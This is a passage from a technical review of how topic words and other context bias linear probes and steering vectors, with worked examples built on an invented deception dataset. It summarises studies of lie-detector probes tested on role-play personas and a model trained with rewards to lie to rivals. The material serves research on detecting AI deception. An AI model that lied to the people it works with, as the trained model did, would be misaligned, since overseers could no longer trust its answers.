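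The drops in the probe's own accuracy are more informative about how much it depends on wording. When judging whether a request needs outside information, its accuracy fell from 97% on the ordinary queries to 73% on the misleading queries aimed at that label. For processing, it fell from 97% to 67%, and for changes in the world, only from 99% to 97%. The same method and training queries therefore produced one direction that stayed accurate on misleading queries and two that became much less accurate. Some of the drop may be because the misleading queries are also harder or written differently. Testing a second version of each query with a neutral phrase, such as "Item List" in place of "Current Stock", would isolate the effect of the words.

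## How contextual bias misleads linear probes

Researchers usually check a linear probe by training it on a random part of the labelled texts and measuring its accuracy on the rest. This check exposes a probe that has memorised its training texts, but it misses contextual bias. A random split gives both parts the same mix of topics and labels, so a context word that predicts the label in training predicts it equally well in the test.

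A probe that detects only banking is 80% accurate on the deception dataset, and it would score about the same on a random test split. In general,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g,$$

where $g$ runs over the four combinations of topic and label, $\pi_g$ is a combination's share of the test set and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy within it. The banking detector scores 100% on the two combinations that make up 80% of the test set, and zero on the other two. Only the remaining 20% of passages can distinguish it from a deception detector. A probe with 90% held-out accuracy could therefore be wrong on half of the passages where topic and label disagree. A larger test set from the same sources would estimate the 90% more precisely without changing this.

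Better tests break the link between the label and the other property in the test data. Only the first experiment below varies the subject matter of texts. The others concern the content of images, or the instructions and roles given to a language model, so they support the argument about topic words only by analogy.

### Varying the correlation between subject and sentiment

*From Isolation to Entanglement* uses a grammar to generate sentences with known labels for domain (news, science, fantasy or other), sentiment, tense and voice. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is a positive science sentence in the present tense and active voice. The full training corpus has 382,459 sentences. The experimenters made positive sentiment more common among the science sentences to set the correlation between "science" and "positive" to a chosen value from 0 to 1.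 They then trained logistic-regression probes on the middle layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

The 1,007 test sentences had no built-in correlation between the concepts, so a positive-sentiment probe that relied on scientific vocabulary would perform worse on them. Performance, measured as the correlation between a probe's output and the true label, stayed level as the correlation between the concepts in the training data rose from 0 to 0.5, then fell. The probes still outperformed the unsupervised methods up to a training correlation of 0.9, but not when the correlation was complete.

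If each property occurs in half of the texts, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the positive texts and 25% of the negative ones are about science, and a correlation of 0.9 means that 95% and 5% are. In the deception dataset, the correlation between banking and deception is 0.61, which is beyond the range where the curve is flat.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* concludes that, with the best architecture, researchers may not need to worry about a correlated concept unless the correlation is nearly complete. That seems too optimistic for a typical contrastive dataset. With 400 texts and a correlation of 0.9, only 20 texts are exceptions to the pattern, whereas a corpus of several hundred thousand sentences can contain thousands. The grammar also marks sentiment with explicit words such as "brilliant" and "remarkable", but a deceptive passage may contain no word that indicates deception.

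The flat part of the curve also applies only to trained probes. The experiment did not include difference-in-means vectors, whose topic component grows with even the smallest imbalance.

### Concept directions trained on false positives

An experiment on images shows how accurate a probe can be without having seen the concept at all. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind they followed the same procedure:

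1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images that contain the object, say a horse, and 50 that do not.
2. Apply this probe to further images without horses, and keep the ones it wrongly labels "horse" until there are 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from images without horses, as if the false positives did contain horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

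The ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average, where guessing would give 50%. The probes trained on false positives were 74% accurate, although none of their training images contained the object. The two directions for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms.

This is strong evidence that accuracy alone does not establish what a probe detects, but weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary probe's direction is spurious. A cow that the horse probe mistakes for a horse shares legs and a coat with horses, as well as a meadow background, and some of those features belong to the concept of a horse. The procedure also selects images that score high on the first direction, so the second direction will somewhat resemble the first regardless of what the first contains. The cosine of 0.62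 therefore does not estimate how much of the first direction is due to background.

The same procedure would work on text. In the deception dataset, many of the honest passages that a biased probe labels deceptive would be about bank clerks. A second probe trained to separate these false positives from other honest passages would largely detect banking, and could still be about 80% accurate. Reading the false positives is useful even without a second probe, because a shared setting is easy to recognise.

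Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to report alongside accuracy. The first, hard accuracy, is the probe's accuracy on test images with their backgrounds swapped for random images that don't contain the object. A horse probe that relies on pasture fails when the background is something else.

The second measure, the segmentation score, uses outlines of the object. The probe's score is a sum of contributions from different positions in the image. Write $\phi_i^+$ for the map of positive contributions in image $i$, and $m_i$ for a mask that is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The segmentation score is then

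$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i \cdot \phi_i^+}{\sum_{h,w}\phi^+_{i,h,w}},$$

the average share of the positive evidence that lies inside the object. Even a probe with evenly spread evidence would score the average fraction of the image that the object covers, so that fraction is the baseline.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, compares each image with an altered version that should leave the concept unchanged, such as a mirror image, a greyscale copy or a copy with a different background. If the alteration moves the activation by $\Delta z_i$ and the direction $v$ has length 1,

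$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the alteration never changes the score. However, even a random direction has a value of about 0.98 in a space of 2,048 dimensions, because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change.

| Direction | Accuracy | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Evidence inside object | Robustness to new background |
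|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Probe fitted to object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |

With random backgrounds, the accuracy of the two usual kinds of direction fell almost to chance. The probe fitted to outlines was the least accurate on ordinary images but the most accurate on the altered ones, so ranking by accuracy on ordinary images would have reversed the order. Some of the drop may have occurred because pasted backgrounds look unnatural.

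More training images improved the accuracy of the logistic-regression probes but not of the difference in means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging. If a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a trained classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image.

Hard accuracy corresponds to moving a deceptive passage to another setting. The segmentation score also has a counterpart for text. When the activation is an average over $T$ tokens, a linear probe's score is

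$$s(x) = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w\cdot h_t,$$

so a researcher can mark the sentences in which the deception takes place and calculate how much of the positive evidence comes from their tokens. The result needs cautious reading, because each token's vector also reflects earlier tokens, so a sentence about a lie can carry evidence of the bank that appeared two sentences before.

### Lie detectors and their training data

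Some linear probes are meant to detect a language model's lies from its activations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on false answers that a model gives because it is playing a role. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, tells the model that it is, for example, a staunch flat-earther. The user then asks whether the Earth is a globe. The test uses 15 such personas and 1,486 questions. The same model's answer as an ordinary assistant is taken as the true one, and an answer that contradicts it counts as a lie even if it fits the persona.

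In the first test, each answer appears after the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can identify the false answers from the prompt alone. In the second, both answers appear after the persona prompt. In the third, the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. In one item, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". Other items require round brackets, so the type of bracket alone doesn't indicate which answer is true.

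The table gives the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. One of the eight probes appears in two versions, and the last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| What distinguishes the classes in training | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
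| Honest or dishonest instruction before the same true facts (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction before the same true facts (principal components) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest or deceptive instruction, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
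| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Chat replies, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The training data explain several of the failures. The logistic-regression probe in the third row was trained on the same true facts under instructions to be honest and instructions to be dishonest. Its training data therefore contain no contrast between true and false content, and it performs close to chance when both answers share a prompt.

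That probe also shows that relying on validation scores can lead to the wrong choice of layer. The study usually took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data from the probe's own training set, which for this probe was layer 4. At that layer, the AUROC was 0.645 with the answers' own prompts and 0.472 with a shared one. Layer 4 probably scored well on the validation data because the wording of the instruction is easy to read from early layers. The table uses layer 22, which von Klinski and colleagues selected using a separate role-play dataset.

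The "Did you lie?" probe was also trained on examples in which the instruction agreed with the label. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the persona prompt, but rose to 0.991 when the same answers both followed the ordinary assistant prompt. Changing only the role in the prompt therefore reversed how the probe ranked the answers. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt used identical prompts for its truthful and dishonest examples, and its performance hardly changed between the first two tests.

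The clearest case is the probe trained on chat replies, where the user asks the model to state a fact, so a false reply also disobeys the request. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with system prompts that required the wrong answer, such as an instruction to always answer "No" when the truth is "Yes". They included both answers and labelled them by truth. In a version of the probe trained on the same two subjects as before (city locations and Spanish word meanings), adding these examples raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.975 with a shared persona prompt. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since they designed the extra examples to separate truth from compliance. The improvement on the personas is better evidence, because none of the training examples contained a persona.

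Some failures come from where the activation is read, not from a correlated property. The probe for plain statements scored 0.628 on the first test when von Klinski and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the statement, and 0.900 when they read it at the token that ends the model's turn.

The same training data can also have different effects in different models. The probe trained on repeated or contradicted prompts scored 0.032 on the compliance test in Llama but 0.989 in Gemma 3 27B. With a shared persona prompt, the principal-components probe scored 0.824 in Llama but 0.201 in Gemma 3. A correlation in the training data gives a probe a possible shortcut, but only testing in each model can show whether the probe uses it.

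Two further tests reversed other correlations. One made the false answer the more likely continuation, and the other made it the answer that the persona privately believes. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three reversal tests but only 0.171 with a shared persona prompt. Some other property of the role-play, which the study did not identify, must have caused the low score.

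### Separating instructions when no one lies

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested whether probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions, like some in the table, can tell the two apart when the responses contain no lies. The experiment used a game in which the system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. As a control, Jayabahu inserted responses that name no value, and are therefore neither true nor false, and trained probes to tell whether the preceding instruction had been honest or deceptive.

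In two model families, the probes separated the instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. They cannot have detected lying, because no response was a lie. For these results, each test example came from the same episode of the game as some training examples. When Jayabahu held out whole episodes and wordings of the instruction, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95. Jayabahu warns that this split also left fewer training examples (1,260 instead of 2,100) and fewer wordings (three instead of five), so overlap between training and test is only one possible cause of the drop.

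The main experiment uses probes trained only on ally trials, where the true value always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. Such a probe could be detecting either, just as a probe trained only on fraud could be detecting deception or banking. Jayabahu tested these probes on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals and did so on every rival trial. On those trials, the probes' AUROC for the true value averaged 0.006 over three training runs. Reversing the scores would rank the true values almost perfectly, so the scores still carried information about the true value.

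Probes trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000. They used about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels.

Another result directly shows what held-out accuracy can miss. Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a particular system prompt. Both were trained on ally trials, one with that prompt and the other with a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

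### Searching without labels

Leaving out the labels does not avoid the problem. An unsupervised method looks for a direction with some general property, such as large variation or consistent answers to related questions, and the researcher interprets the direction afterwards. As Jayabahu notes, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that searching for knowledge through consistency can select features other than knowledge.

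A salient topic can also dominate the first component in principal component analysis, because that component follows the direction of greatest variation, whatever it represents. In the two-axis example, the first component has a cosine of 0.94 with the topic axis and only 0.34 with the concept axis. Balancing the topic across classes removes it from a difference in means, but it does not help here because principal component analysis does not use the labels. If half of each class concerned banking, the first component would point exactly along the topic axis.

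Matched pairs can help if the method searches the differences within pairs, because the shared topic then cancels. The method finds whatever varies most in those differences, so if the generator changed the tone of the passages more than their honesty, the result could be a direction for tone.

### A protocol for testing probes across topics

To hold out whole topics, a researcher labels every passage by topic, then trains the probe several times, each time leaving out one topic and testing only on that topic. The researcher should leave out related subjects, such as bank transfers and cryptocurrency, together because models represent their vocabularies similarly. Each held-out topic needs both deceptive and honest passages. Within a topic, the topic raises the scores of deceptive and honest passages equally, so a probe that detects only banking has an AUROC of 0.5 on banking passages.

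This test shows whether the concept carries over to an unfamiliar setting, but it can miss bias in the final probe. Leaving out banking removes the imbalance that biased the deception dataset, so a probe trained on the other 240 passages may do well on banking passages. The researcher should therefore also test the probe trained on the whole dataset.

Probe evaluations should report the score on the worst topic, because an average can hide a failure in one setting. With a shared persona prompt in Gemma 3, the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.900 over the 15 personas, but only 0.693 for the British wizard from the Harry Potter stories. The probe did worst on fictional personas in all three models.

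The lowest of several results also depends on chance. If a probe's true AUROC were 0.9 in each of ten topics, the lowest measured value would typically be about 0.82 with 20 passages per class in each topic, and about 0.87 with 100. Researchers should therefore report the number of passages and a confidence interval for each topic, and check the lowest result on new passages before drawing conclusions from it.

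The final probe should also be evaluated on the reversed test described earlier, which compares honest banking passages with deceptive passages on other subjects. A within-topic test can't replace it, because it never compares passages from different settings. In the two-axis example, the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.82 within each topic but only 0.10 on the reversed test.

An ordinary test split rarely contains enough of these passages. According to Jayabahu, getting $n$ examples of a group that makes up a share $q$ of the data requires a test set of about $n/q$ examples. Honest banking passages are 5% of the deception dataset, so a test set of 100 would contain about five, and getting 25 would require 500 test passages from the same sources. Writing the missing combinations, in the same style and at the same length as the others, usually takes less work.

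AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a monitor in use needs one. A probe can rank passages well within every topic and still flag nearly every honest passage about banking, because the topic raises their scores above the cut-off. The researcher should therefore set one cut-off on ordinary validation data, apply it to every topic, and report for each topic the share of honest passages above it and the share of deceptive passages below it.

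Choosing the layer, regularisation or probe type on a random validation split favours the same shortcuts as training does. Researchers should instead make these choices using held-out topics or reversed combinations, and report final results on passages they did not use for selection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that, with altered images, a measure loses its diagnostic value if the probe was trained on the same alterations. A good test set should therefore include a few topics that the researcher did not consider when building the training data.

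## How contextual bias misleads steering vectors

When a researcher scores passages with a biased direction, the topic component matters only if the passages differ in topic. But in steering, the researcher adds the direction to the activation of every token the model generates, whatever the prompt is about. This pushes a story about gardening towards banking as much as it pushes an answer about a loan.

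If we scale the difference in means from the invented dataset to length 1, each unit of steering adds 0.64 along the concept axis and 0.77 along the topic axis. Moving an activation the full distance from honest to deceptive then takes $1/0.64 = 1.56$ units, compared with 1 unit for a vector that contains only deception. The biased vector therefore changes the activation more for the same change in the concept.

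A negative strength reverses both the concept and topic components of a steering vector. Suppose a bank steers its customer assistant towards honesty by subtracting 1.56 units along the vector. This also subtracts 1.2 units along the topic axis, where banking text lies at 2, so it moves the assistant away from the subject its customers ask about.

The effect can also build up over a long text. Each new token takes information from earlier tokens, which the researcher has already steered, and once the model has written "password", it continues from a text that contains the word. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows that the effects of constant steering can accumulate. In 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, steering with a plain difference in means kept about half of the replies on the target concept throughout, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65%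 to 13%, which the paper attributes to repetition loops. The paper did not plant a topic in this experiment, so contextual bias may have had no part in the decline.

### Signs in the steered text

Steering with a biased vector can add unrelated words from the dataset's contexts, such as "passwords" in a gardening story. At higher steering strengths, the answer may be about banking instead of the prompt's topic.

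Contextual bias also narrows the range of usable steering strengths. Suppose answers leave the subject of the prompt once the push along the topic axis exceeds 1, which is halfway to banking. The biased vector reaches this limit at a strength of 1.3 units, when it has added only 0.83 along the concept axis, so no strength gives the full shift to deception while keeping the answer on its subject.

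A researcher can measure this range by setting a minimum quality and finding the largest effect among the steering strengths that meet it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this for seven emotions in three models, with relevance and fluency rated from 0 to 100. When the minimum for both ratings rose from 75 to 90, the average gain over the unsteered models fell from 274% to 180% for the plain difference in means and from 340% to 276% for the paper's method, Contrastive Covariance Steering. This method projects variation shared with other classes out of the vector, so its smaller drop is consistent with less contamination, but the experiment did not measure what the plain vector contained.

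Steering too strongly with an unbiased vector can also make answers less relevant. Another method in the paper answered a question about quarterly profits with a paragraph on personal choices and collective responsibility. The judge model gave it 2 out of 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance. The target concept was accountability, so the answer had drifted towards the concept itself. To distinguish this from contextual bias, the researcher has to check which subject the answer drifted to.

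### The planted-topic experiment

The most direct evidence that contextual bias damages steering comes from an experiment in the same paper on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts are short descriptions such as "words related to fishing". A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

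The experimenters clustered the instructions' activations into five topic groups, then built balanced and skewed training sets of equal size. The balanced sets kept the natural proportions of the topics, while the skewed sets took about 90% of their examples from one group. Because the sets were the same size, a lower score after skewing cannot be due to fewer texts.

The uncorrected vector in this experiment runs from the average of all class means to the mean of the target class. In the two-axis model, this vector's topic component is $b\,(p_t - \bar p)$, where $p_t$ is the topic's share in the target class and $\bar p$ is its average share over all classes.

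| Vector | Training set | AxBench score | Cosine with topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Balanced | 0.565 | – |
| Uncorrected | Skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Uncorrected, topic direction removed | Skewed | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | Skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew lowered the uncorrected vector's score by 46%. This understates the damage because unsteered answers score above zero, averaging about 0.16 over the 50 AxBench concepts in the paper's main comparison. If the ten concepts here have a similar baseline, the skew removed about 64% of the gain from steering. A cosine of 0.849 means that the topic component was 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector.

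The third row of the table uses the same skewed texts and the same vector as the second row, with only the topic direction deleted, and the score returns to 0.583. The skewed texts therefore still contained enough information about the concept, and nearly all of the drop in score came from the topic direction. The score is 0.018 higher than with the balanced set. The natural proportions may already have contained some bias, but with ten concepts the difference may be noise.

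Deleting the topic direction requires topic labels, but Contrastive Covariance Steering does not. Its score on the skewed set was 88% of its score on the balanced set. This result needs independent confirmation because it comes from the paper that proposed the method. The comparison between the uncorrected vector with and without its topic direction doesn't depend on the new method, although the experimenters chose how severe the skew was.

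The paper describes the skew only as oversampling. It does not specify which classes were oversampled, which model the experimenters steered, or how they computed the topic direction. The choice of classes matters because a topic that made up 90% of every class would cancel out of the vector. The cosine of 0.849 shows that it did not cancel, so the topic's share presumably differed between the target class and the others. Without the size of that difference, a researcher cannot use the experiment to predict the damage from a gap of, say, 60 percentage points.

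The bias probably did more damage in this experiment than it would in a typical dataset. The topic groups came from clustering activations, so the model already separates them widely, which corresponds to a large $b$, and the 90% skew is severe. The experiment did not test intermediate levels, so it doesn't show whether a milder skew does proportionally less harm, as the two-axis model would suggest.

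The reported results also don't include how often the steered answers drifted to the planted topic. Such drift could explain the lower score, but so could a weaker push along the concept. When a vector of length 1 has a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, the part perpendicular to that direction has a length of only 0.53. Increasing the steering strength could make up for the weaker push until fluency suffers.

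A smaller check in the paper suggests that vectors can pick up unrelated content even when none was planted in the data. The check involved multiplying steering vectors by the model's output matrix to see which words each one promotes. For a concept about dates in computer code, the plain difference-in-means vector from Qwen3-8B promoted "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while Contrastive Covariance Steering promoted code for handling dates and times. For surprise in Gemma-2-9B, the plain vector's top word was "wow", which fits the concept. The paper presents these two concepts as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

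### Steering vectors that capture an answer label

Two studies of reasoning errors found steering vectors dominated by an unintended property, which was an answer label in one study and general correctness in the other. Neither study concerns topic words.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that could not recognise contradictions. For example, given that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice. It answered "entailment" to practically every question, so it was almost always right when the conclusion followed and always wrong when it did not.

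The vector meant to repair this was the mean activation on the questions the model got right minus the mean on those it got wrong. But all the questions it got right were entailments and all those it got wrong were contradictions, so correct reasoning coincided completely with the answer label, just as deception would coincide with banking in a dataset where every deceptive passage is about banking and no honest one is.

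Steering only on the kinds of question that require the answer "contradiction" raised accuracy from 0 to 100%. But on 500 questions that the model had been answering correctly without steering, the same vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

Further experiments support the view that the vector changed the label, not the reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Steering only at the final label token produced the full gain, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. Adding a constant to the label's output score gave the same accuracy as the vector on the original questions and on three other reasoning tests.

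The collapse may be specific to the steering strength of 1.5 that Yuan and Vlachos chose. They write that no strength restores contradiction detection without destroying performance on entailments. This conflicts with their table, where accuracy on the source questions is 100% at every strength from 0.25 to 1.0 and 68% at 1.5. The false contradictions are therefore good evidence about the vector at 1.5 but weak evidence about its effect at lower strengths.

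For a deception dataset, the equivalent test would be to steer towards honesty on subjects where the model is already honest. A vector that encodes only honesty should change little, but one with a banking component would still change the subject matter.

### A shared direction in medical errors

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct particular kinds of error in answers to medical multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell into three groups: gaps in knowledge, breaks in the reasoning, and "overthinking", which means long wrong answers to questions that the model gets right in at least 60% of attempts. For each group, Liu subtracted the mean activation of the wrong answers from the mean activation of correct ones.

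On average, 88% of each vector lay along a single direction that separates incorrect from correct answers in general. The vectors for the three kinds of error had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.82. The overlap was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 59% of each vector lay along the shared direction and the mean cosine similarity was 0.34.

Some overlap is unavoidable when every vector contrasts errors with correct answers. To check whether this explains the result, Liu compared overthinking directly with gaps in knowledge, leaving out the correct answers. The resulting direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the correctness direction. But this comparison is also imbalanced, because overthinking by definition occurs on questions that the model usually gets right.

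Steering did not correct the errors. On 1,273 test questions, the vectors for specific kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4), and steering along the shared direction lowered it by 12.1 points. Liu interprets this to mean that the vectors overlap with computation the model needs for the task, but he grants that the shared direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. If so, the shared direction is not contamination in the sense that banking contaminates deception.

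Steering also changed many individual answers even when average accuracy stayed the same. When Liu reran three of the conditions and examined the full outputs, steering had changed 38 to 56% of the answers and pushed them towards one option, which then made up 33 to 52% of all answers. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that a vector was too weak to have an effect.

### Agreement between pairs

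Before steering, a researcher can check whether the pairs in a contrastive dataset point in the same direction. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the negative activation from the positive one and computes the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector. The average over all pairs is called the directional agreement.

Braun and colleagues found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) that agreement predicts how well a vector steers. Across their 36 multiple-choice datasets, higher agreement went with a larger average effect and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. The share of such questions ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Agreement was high in the six datasets that steered best, while in the worst six many differences were nearly perpendicular to the vector. They ranked the datasets on 500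 prompts separate from the 250 pairs used for each vector, so the prediction does not depend on training and testing with the same questions.

A low value therefore suggests that one fixed vector may steer poorly. But a high value does not rule out contextual bias, because a context word that appears on the positive side of every pair also makes the differences more similar.

The two-axis model can show the size of this effect. Suppose each difference contains a concept shift of 1 and random noise with a squared length of 3, spread over many dimensions. Without bias, the agreement is $1/\sqrt{1+3} = 0.5$. The table shows what happens when some pairs also differ in topic, which adds a shift of 2.

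| Topic difference within pairs | Agreement | Cosine of vector with concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Banking on the deceptive side only, in 10% of pairs | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Banking on the deceptive side only, in 60% of pairs | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Banking on the deceptive side only, in every pair | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Banking on one side of every pair, equally often on each | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The dataset with the highest agreement gives the most biased vector in the table, so a researcher who selected a dataset by agreement would choose the worst one. The last row has the lowest agreement, but its vector points exactly along the concept because the topic differences cancel in the average.

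The experiments of Braun and colleagues do not test this possibility, because both members of each pair they analysed have the same prompt and differ only in the answer token. The answer token could have a similar effect. If the answer that matched the behaviour were usually "Yes", the difference between "Yes" and "No" would raise the agreement whether or not the model represented the behaviour consistently.

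They also found that vectors steer better when the positive and negative activations are well separated along the steering direction. A difference in topic can also increase this separation. A vector that steers successfully on similar questions may still be biased, because a shift towards the topic may go unnoticed when the prompts are already about it.

### Evaluating steered text for topic drift

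Test prompts should be on subjects unrelated to the context words. The emotion tests in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* are a good example. They apply all seven emotion vectors to the same 55 neutral writing tasks about everyday activities, such as a story about someone shopping for groceries. Because the prompts are shared, any difference in subject matter between the outputs comes from the vectors. Steering some banking prompts with a negative strength would also show whether the answers move away from banking.

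Concept, relevance and fluency need separate scores. AxBench uses a separate call to the judge model for each score, which prevents one rating from influencing another, and the fluency judge sees neither the concept nor the instruction. The judge might also penalise successful steering if relevance is poorly defined. In the emotion tests, the judge is instructed to lower the relevance score only for a change of topic, format or purpose, and not for a strong expression of the emotion.

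A combined score can hide losses in relevance and fluency caused by steering. In a study with 23 human raters, Contrastive Covariance Steering had the highest combined score of the five conditions, but the raters found its answer less relevant than the unsteered one on 41% of the instructions and less fluent on 33%. The judge model's ratings also need checking against human ratings. Across individual answers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 for both concept and relevance but only 0.19 for fluency, partly because the human raters gave 77% of the answers the top mark for fluency.

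Even three separate scores can miss contextual bias. These invented answers to a request for a story about a gardener show why:

| Steered story | Concept (deception) | Relevance | Fluency | Banking words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gardener sells diseased roses as healthy | High | High | High | None |
| A gardener tricks a neighbour out of a bank password | High | High | High | Several |
| A caller poses as a bank's security team | High | Low | High | Many |
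| An honest gardener forgets the password to an online account | Low | High | High | Several |

The first two stories receive the same scores, although only the second shows the influence of the banking passages. To detect this influence, the researcher has to count the answers that contain at least one context word from the training data. If 2% of 200 unsteered answers and 10% of 200 steered answers contained a banking word, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

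A deception vector might make a model write about money more often even if the dataset behind the vector was unbiased, because models have presumably read many stories about fraud. An increase relative to unsteered text therefore does not by itself prove that the dataset was biased. The best comparison is with a second vector, made from a dataset with the same concept and a balanced mix of settings. The researcher should compare the two vectors at strengths that give equal concept scores, since stronger steering tends to increase the effect of everything the vector contains.

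Results should cover the whole range of steering strengths, because the best strength for a vector may be just below the point where its answers start to drift. Minimum scores for relevance and fluency help to find the usable range, but they can also exclude concepts from the comparison. When the AxBench evaluation required an average of at least 1.5 out of 2 on both, only 32 of the 50 concepts qualified for every method and model, and at 1.7 none did. The average over the remaining concepts can rise just because the difficult ones have dropped out, so results should include the number of remaining concepts with each score.

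## Building a dataset whose context does not reveal the label

A setting does not reveal the label if it occurs equally often with both labels. The researcher can arrange this before writing any passages by crossing the settings with the labels, so that every combination of a setting and a label gets the same number of texts. The steps, in order, are:

1. Define the concept and its opposite in a sentence or two.
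2. List the settings in which the direction has to work.
3. Give each setting the same number of positive and negative texts.
4. For each pair, write a setup with the people, the place and the events up to the point where the two texts diverge. Then write both texts from it.
5. Vary the wording, genre and author from pair to pair, but keep the genre and author the same within a pair.
6. Count words and topics in the two classes, using the measures described earlier.
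7. Rewrite the pairs behind any imbalance, or drop them. Dropping only one text of a pair would create a new imbalance.
8. Keep some settings, chosen in advance, for testing only.

Deception might be defined as one person leading another to believe something false, in contrast to someone in the same position who tells the truth. Under this definition, a builder who plasters over damp is deceptive even if he never says anything false.

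### Rebalancing the invented dataset

The original dataset had 140 banking passages among the 200 deceptive ones and 20 among the 200 honest ones. The researcher replaces it with this one:

| Rebalanced dataset | Banking or online accounts | Other settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive passages | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Honest passages | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The gap in shares is now

$$p_+ - p_- = \frac{100}{200} - \frac{100}{200} = 0,$$

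so the difference in means is $(1, 2 \times 0) = (1, 0)$, which points exactly along the concept axis. The rule that calls every banking passage deceptive is right about 100 deceptive and 100 honest passages, or 50% of the total, which is no better than guessing.

If the researcher reuses the old passages where possible, they need to write 120 new ones, 80 honest passages about banking and 40 deceptive passages about other settings. If they only deleted passages, at most 160 would remain in two equal classes, because the old dataset has only 20 honest passages about banking and 60 deceptive passages about other settings.

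The "other settings" column can hide another imbalance. If its honest passages were all about hiking and its deceptive ones all about house sales, hiking would have a gap of 50 points. It is safer to divide banking into five settings (such as loans, cards and telephone calls) with 20 pairs each, and to use ten other settings with 10 pairs each. Holding out one banking setting and two others for testing leaves 80 banking and 80 other passages in each class of the training set, so the gap is still zero.

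Using many settings also helps if deception shifts activations differently in each one, a problem that matching cannot solve. Suppose each of $k$ equally common settings adds its own shift of length $g$, at right angles to the others and to the concept axis. The average of these shifts has length $g/\sqrt{k}$. If $g$ is as large as the concept shift, the resulting vector's cosine with the concept axis is 0.71 with one setting and 0.95 with ten.

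### Why balancing one word is not enough

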